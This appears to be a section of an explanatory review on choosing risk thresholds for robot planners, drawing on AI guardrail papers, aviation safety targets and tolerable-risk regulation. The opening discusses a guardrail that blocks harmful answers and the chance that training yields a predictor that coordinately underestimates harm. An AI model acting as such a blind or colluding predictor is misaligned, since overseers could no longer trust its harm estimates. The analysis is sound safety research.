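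*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a guardrail that limits how much an answer adds to the risk of harm, relative to the risk already present. It blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log odds of harm by a set amount or more. If the limit is a doubling of the odds, a release may raise the probability of harm from one in a million to almost two in a million, or from 20% to almost 33%. The rule also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, which may be false for a system that gives emergency warnings.

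The paper sets a separate limit for the whole deployment, because many individually acceptable releases can add up to a large risk. If 20 releases each nearly doubled the odds of a harm and the effects accumulated, its probability could rise from one in a million to about one half. The paper suggests dividing this limit among the releases or keeping a running risk budget. Anyone doing this in a real deployment would first have to establish how the increases combine.

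The paper's main theorem concerns the risk that training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. Its bound is the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with similar training error. The second is the factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that both numbers are small but says that neither can be computed directly in practice. In one example, a mental-health chatbot can cause severe harm to 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If each misjudgment had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. If a single blind spot caused all the misjudgments, the probability could be vastly larger, just as one reflection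 can make every view of a path misleading.

The guarantee is also relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, not to the truth. It doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes due to missing data, so a hazard that the data don't reveal can still cause harm. The paper reports no experiments and leaves empirical validation to future work.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead describes an agent that returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes pursuing its goal risky. The paper proves that the agent's own policy will not trigger any given simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. Returning control gives the agent an alternative when it would otherwise have to stop, but the protection depends on the mentor's behaviour, and a version that a computer could run remains future work.

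### What a clean test record shows

Testing can reveal a wrong probability without anyone knowing its cause, but it takes many runs to confirm a low failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
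|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

To support a claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 runs without a failure. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Scarbro and Mangal's confidence intervals are somewhat wider than this method gives because they split the 5% chance of error between the two ends of the interval. If an output never occurs in n cases, their 95% interval extends up to about 3.7/n.

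The rule assumes that the team chose the system before looking at the results. Suppose engineers test ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 3%, for 100 runs each. The chance that at least one version completes its runs without a failure is 39%, and the team will be tempted to deploy that one. An update that changes the robot's behaviour also resets the count, unless the team can show that the earlier runs still apply.

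The test runs must also resemble the robot's actual work. A simulator built from the planner's own world model omits the same hazards as the model. If the model doesn't include rotten floorboards, even a million simulated runs without a failure give no evidence about the risk from rotten floorboards.

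## How the number is chosen

Even if a robot's probabilities are correct, someone still has to set a limit on the probability of failure. Designers can base it on how bad a failure would be, an accepted failure rate, a curve of task completion against failure, or convention. For the same robot, these approaches can produce limits that differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

### What a threshold implies about costs

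By the break-even formula, setting τ = 0.99 means treating a failure as 99 times as bad as a success is good. The designer can check this ratio against dollar amounts. Suppose a warehouse robot saves $0.20 worth of time by crossing a patch of floor instead of going around it. At τ = 0.99, falling through the floor counts as a loss of $19.80. If the fall would destroy a $20,000 robot, the ratio should be 100,000 and the threshold 0.99999.

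The test is better at detecting thresholds that are too low than ones that are too high, because a threshold above break-even can be justified when readings are easy to get.

The same arithmetic applies to lives if the designer puts a value on preventing a death. If that value is $10 million, the ratio is 50 million, and the robot may cross if the risk of killing someone is at most 2 in 100 million. If 10,000 robots each made 200 crossings a day, always at that limit, they would save time worth $146 million and kill about 15 people each year. Under the formula, this is an even trade, but many people would reject it.

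The main objection to setting thresholds from costs is that people may disagree about what cost to assign to a harm, or deny that one can be assigned. The European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* accepts that safety must be balanced against the benefits people would give up for it, but adds that society may also want to control risks it considers unfair.

Money spent on one kind of safety can't be spent on another, so the trade-off remains even when people refuse to set a price. Radiation guidance from the University of Glasgow applies this argument to shielding. According to the guidance, further shielding is unjustified once the highest dose to a member of the public is a tenth of the natural annual dose, because the money would do more good in health care. The argument is weaker if nobody would spend the savings on health care.

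Irreversible harm makes the loss harder to calculate. If a robot can't be replaced, destroying it also loses the work it would have done later. Suppose a rover gains 10 points for each crossing, loses 90 if it falls, and has 100 more crossings to make after this one. Ignoring the risk of those later crossings, a fall now loses 1,090 points, so the threshold is 0.991. On the last crossing, it drops to 0.9. Lowering the threshold this way makes sense only when the extra loss is future work, because an injury to a bystander is just as bad on the last crossing as on the first.

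Waiting can also be valuable if the designer may later learn how serious the harm would be. For example, a robot might be about to scrape a cave wall that archaeologists will survey next month. If the robot waits, it can still scrape the wall after the survey, which is a reason to require more confidence before scraping it now.

### Aviation's target levels of safety

Regulators often start with an acceptable accident rate, which in aviation is called a *target level of safety*. One such target applies between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where reducing the vertical separation between aircraft to 1,000 feet adds six flight levels, according to ICAO (2008), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The target allows at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, and at most half of that may come from technical causes, such as faulty altimeters.

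The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) estimated the risk in its region at 1.51 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for 2023. At 1,182,067 flight hours a year, that is one fatal accident in about 560 years, while the target allows one in about 169 years.

Nobody can check such rates by counting crashes, so the agency calculates them from a model of how often aircraft would overlap in all three dimensions, and from reports of aircraft at the wrong height. There were 65 reports in 2023. In one, air traffic controllers passed on an aircraft's height as 31,000 feet when it was at 33,000. The error lasted 13 minutes and accounted for almost half of the estimated operational risk, which made up 93% of the total. If nobody had reported it, the estimate would have been much lower, although the flights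 would have been no safer. The agency therefore also assesses how willing pilots and controllers are to report mistakes.

Aviation also has limits for individual equipment failures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, engineers attributed about 10% of accidents to aircraft systems, or four per 10 million flight hours, and set a goal of fewer than one per 10 million. They then assumed that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing the goal equally among these conditions gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

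The limit for each failure condition is an equal share of the total allowed risk under the union bound, so it depends on how many conditions are assumed. If an aircraft had 300 of them, each at its limit, the total could reach three accidents per 10 million hours, not far below the four that the goal was meant to improve on.

Some risks have no usable probability. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exempts certain cabin emergency equipment from its general probability requirements. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) says the probability of the relevant failures "cannot be determined" because evacuations vary so much. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. A robot designer could do the same for a hazard whose probability is only a guess, for example by fitting a guard rail.

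### Published figures for tolerable risk

Other regulators limit the risk to a person instead of the accident rate of a machine. The UK's Health Protection Agency recommended limiting the risk from certain events at a radioactive waste facility to 1 in 100,000 per year for the more highly exposed members of the public. For workers, a Royal Society study group concluded in 1983 that a continuing annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 from occupational causes might be acceptable, according to the University of Glasgow's guidance.

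Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists figures from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ a year. The Canadian Dam Association's figure for dam failure is 10⁻³, the UK health and safety figure for large industrial plants is 10⁻⁴, and the Dutch figures are 10⁻⁵ for existing facilities and 10⁻⁶ for new ones. The figures aren't all comparable, because some apply to an individual and others to a whole population.

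These numbers come partly from political judgments. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation bases its targets for accident risks on arguments at public inquiries and on policy statements about acceptable risk. It explains that the targets are not legal limits, and nuclear operators don't have to use them.

British practice also requires reducing some risks that are already below the limit. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe three regions of risk: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A risk in the tolerable region must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Giving a planner a penalty for risk as well as a limit has a similar effect, because the planner then has a reason to reduce risk below the limit.

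Converting an accepted risk into a working limit requires estimating how harmful each exposure is. King's College London's *Concepts of Risk* gives an example from radiation protection. Data from 1977 implied that a dose of 50 millisieverts in a year would cause a fatal cancer in about 1 in 1,600 people. This was below the accepted limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers, so British regulations set the maximum dose at 50 millisieverts. Scientists later reappraised the evidence. If the risk per unit of dose had proved three times as high, the same maximum dose would have carried a risk of about 1 in 540, and regulators would have had to lower it to 27 millisieverts to stay at 1 in 1,000.

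A confidence threshold may likewise have to rise if a robot's camera proves overconfident, even though the accepted failure rate hasn't changed.

### From a yearly rate to a single crossing

Suppose an operator accepts one failure a year from a robot that makes 200 crossings a day. One failure in 73,000 crossings is a risk of about 1.4 in 100,000 per crossing, so the threshold τ is 0.999986. With the usual 80% sensor and an initial belief of 0.85, "safe" readings would have to outnumber "unsafe" ones by seven. This would take about 12 readings on a safe patch, and the sensor's errors would have to be independent.

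"One failure a year" here means an average of one. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 63%. An operator who wants a 95% chance of a year without failures needs a limit of about 7 in 10 million per crossing, which is 20 times stricter. The operator also has to say whether the limit applies to each robot or to the whole fleet. With 100 robots, a limit of one failure a year per robot allows an average of 100 failures a year across the fleet.

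The conversion gives the average risk allowed per crossing, but τ applies to the riskiest crossing the robot may make. Suppose 99% of crossings are on sound floors with a risk of one in a million each. Together they would cause 0.07 failures per year, out of the one allowed. The other 730 crossings could then carry a risk of 0.13% each, about 90 times the equal share. A designer who knows this mix could set τ at 0.9987, but the failure rate would exceed the target if the robot later moved to a building with a larger share of doubtful floors.

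If the limit is on deaths, the designer also needs to know who is exposed and how often a failure kills someone. The table assumes that all 73,000 crossings in a year expose the same person.

| Accepted risk of death per year | Limit per crossing if every failure kills | Limit per crossing if one failure in 1,000 kills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Royal Society group, workers) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
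| 1 in 100,000 (HPA, public near a waste site) | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (Netherlands, new facilities) | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The assumption about how often failures kill changes the result as much as the choice between the strictest and most lenient figures.

Choosing the wrong unit can also distort a limit. MathPages, a mathematics website, compares two aircraft systems that each have a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour on 10-hour flights. The first system's risk grows with flight length, while the second's is the same on every flight. On two-hour flights, the first still has a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the second has a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹. Similarly, a robot's risk from crossing a floor depends on the number of crossings, so an hourly limit would allow less risk per crossing for a robot that crosses often than for one that crosses rarely.

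The main objection to this approach is that a rate accepted for one activity may not suit another. *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, an air traffic manual, finds many gaps and inconsistencies even among aviation's own targets and proposes deriving them from accident data. But accident data don't show what rate people should accept, and none exist for a new kind of robot. Meeting a target may also not be enough to establish that a system is safe. ICAO considers the target level of safety insufficient on its own for the narrower vertical spacing over Africa.

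### Reading the trade-off curve

A designer can also run the planner at several limits and plot the completion rate against the failure rate. Suppose the floor-patch robot always takes five readings, then crosses if its belief is at least τ. Its initial belief is 0.85, as before. The table shows the results for the usual sensor and for one that is right 90% of the time.

| τ | 80% sensor: completed | 80% sensor: failed | 90% sensor: completed | 90% sensor: failed |
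|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80.1% | 0.87% | 84.3% | 0.13% |
| 0.99 | 62.7% | 0.10% | 78.1% | 0.007% |
| 0.999 | 27.9% | 0.005% | 78.1% | 0.007% |

With the 80% sensor, raising τ from 0.95 to 0.99 gives up about 23 completed crossings for each failure avoided, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 gives up about 363. A designer willing to give up at most 100 completed crossings to avoid one failure should therefore choose 0.99.

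Each sensor has its own curve because the sensor determines how well the robot can tell safe patches from unsafe ones. At τ = 0.95 and τ = 0.99, the better sensor gives more completed crossings and fewer failures. At τ = 0.999, it nearly triples the number of completed crossings, but failures rise from 0.005% to 0.007%. The stricter threshold makes no difference with this sensor because four "safe" readings out of five already meet it.

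Aviation has a similar trade-off between safety and the number of aircraft in the sky. Campos and Marques (2016) point out in *On a dimensionless alternative to the ICAO target level of safety* that the probability of a collision depends on the separation between aircraft and the accuracy of their positions. Better accuracy therefore allows more traffic at the same level of safety.

Extra caution usually prevents fewer failures for the same effort as risk falls, because each reduction leaves less risk to remove. The Open University gives the example of a risk of 1 in 1,000. Cutting it to 1 in 10,000 removes 90% of the original risk, so the next tenfold cut can remove only 9%. For a robot making 73,000 crossings a year, the first cut prevents about 66 failures and the second about 6.6. If the robot can keep taking readings with the 80% sensor, each tenfold cut takes about 2.8 extra readings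 per safe patch. That is about 3,100 readings for each failure prevented by the first cut, and about 31,000 for each prevented by the second.

Published robot studies often vary something other than the risk limit. Moss and colleagues varied BetaZero's penalty on the LightDark problem, but ran ConstrainedZero on that problem at only one limit. Bengio and colleagues varied the limit C for their guardrails, but on a bandit problem, not a robot.

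In the problem where a robot finds its position by bumping into walls, Vahs and colleagues varied how quickly the robot had to reduce its uncertainty. They did this by changing the minimum expected improvement in the learned uncertainty score at each measurement. A low minimum lets the robot delay locating itself. They made 100 runs at each value and measured path length only in successful runs.

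| Required improvement per measurement | Reached the goal | Avoided the danger zone | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 97% | 7.19 m |
| 1 | 96% | 97% | 7.12 m |
| 0.4 | 97% | 88% | 4.22 m |
| 0.1 | 82% | 89% | 3.07 m |

Going from 0.4 to 1 added 2.9 metres to the average path and prevented nine entries into the danger zone per hundred runs, or about 32 metres of extra travel per entry prevented. Going from 1 to 2 added a little distance without improving safety. At 0.1, the robot reached the goal less often and was about as likely to enter the danger zone as at 0.4.

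The nominal risk limit was the same at every setting, so a designer who looked only at the limit would have missed these differences in safety.

A curve shows how much performance is lost as safety increases, but not how much safety to choose. Designers may look for a bend in the curve, but its position depends on the scales of the axes. Choosing from a curve can also tempt designers to start from the completion rate a customer wants and accept whatever failure rate comes with it.

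### Numbers chosen by convention

Many planning papers use round limits such as 1% or 5% with little explanation. Moss and colleagues mention the targets used in aviation and finance, but they don't derive their own limits from them. Vahs and colleagues give no reason for requiring 99% safety between measurements in two of their problems. They lowered the requirement to 90% for the wall-bumping problem so that the robot would move, but they don't explain why a 10% risk would be acceptable.

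Huang and colleagues give more justification for their limits. They used 1% in their first simulation so that they could measure the collision rate in a reasonable number of runs. In the second, they used one in a million per task, which they intended to match about one collision per year of operation. Their tasks lasted up to 25 seconds, and a year contains about 1.26 million 25-second periods, so the figures agree if the vehicle operates around the clock. A truck that works 2,000 hours a year would have about 0.29 collisions a year at the same limit. They give no reason for the values they used in the test on a real truck.

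A conventional limit is reasonable when researchers only want to compare planners on the same problem. It is much less suitable for a robot at work, because the number of failures it allows depends on whether it applies to each crossing or to a whole year. If the robot making 200 crossings a day took the full 1% risk allowed by τ = 0.99 on each crossing, it would fail 730 times a year on average. If the 1% limit covered the whole year, the robot would fail at most about once in a hundred years on average.

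### Who should set the limit?

A company that benefits from completed tasks may choose a looser limit than the people its robots could injure. Suppose a crossing saves the company $0.20 and an injury costs it $50,000 in compensation. The company then breaks even at an injury risk of 4 in a million per crossing. If the injured person's actual loss is equivalent to $1 million, the limit should be 0.2 in a million. The company's limit is 20 times as high because it leaves out most of the harm.

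Making the company pay for the full harm would correct this calculation, but the people at risk may still object that nobody consulted them. It seems better for a regulator, or another body accountable to those people, to set the maximum risk, and for the operator to decide how far below it to go. The operator knows more about the cost of extra readings and detours, so it can more easily find cheap ways to reduce the risk.

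The people affected also need to know what risk they are being asked to accept. The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which first published its Tolerability document on nuclear risk in 1988, argued that the public ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks and how they are controlled. For a robot, that account would have to include the expected number of failures per year and who would be exposed to them, because few people could judge a threshold of 0.999986 on its own.

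An average risk may not show who bears it. Suppose a warehouse accepts one injury a year among 100 workers. On average, each worker would be injured once a century, but if half the risk falls on one person who works beside the busiest doorway, that person can expect an injury every two years. HPA's limit avoids this problem because it applies to the more highly exposed people.

However, HPA's limit applies to each waste facility separately, so someone near several could face a higher total risk. The same could happen with delivery robots. If 50 companies each exposed a pedestrian to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per year, the total would be about 1 in 2,000, even though no company had exceeded its limit. A city might therefore need to set a total limit and divide it among the companies.

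### Different limits for places, objects and people

A single threshold is too strict for some actions or too loose for others when their gains and losses differ. A robot can reasonably take more risk with a plastic cup than with a glass one, and more on a floor close to the ground than on one above a stairwell. A larger gain can also justify more risk. A robot carrying a defibrillator may cross a possibly unsafe floor that it should avoid when carrying parcels, because the patient could die if it is delayed.

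The robot may not know which threshold applies. Suppose an object has a 90% chance of being a plastic cup and a 10% chance of being an irreplaceable glass. Moving it successfully gains 1 point, and dropping it loses 1 point if it is plastic and 999 if it is glass. If the robot assumes the object is plastic because that is more likely, it will move the object when the probability of success is at least 0.5. But the expected loss from a drop is 100.8 points, which raises the threshold to about 0.99. A planner should therefore average the losses over its belief about the object instead of choosing a threshold from its best guess.

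Different limits for different people are harder to justify. A worker's life isn't worth less than a passer-by's, although the Royal Society group's figure for workers is 100 times HPA's figure for the public. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the Royal Society group's covers all occupational risks and HPA's covers a single facility. A higher limit for workers may be defensible if they are trained, paid for the risk and free to refuse it. Children are less predictable than adults and less able to get out of the way, so a robot may need to keep further from them. The probability of harm already includes these differences, so they don't by themselves justify a different limit.

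Separate limits can also shift risk from one group to another. If the limit is looser for workers than for visitors, a planner may choose routes past workers whenever this saves time. The FAA asks aircraft manufacturers to consider risks to ground crew as well as to passengers, where relevant. A robot designer should check the total risk to each group, because a planner can meet the limit on every crossing and still send most traffic past the same few people.
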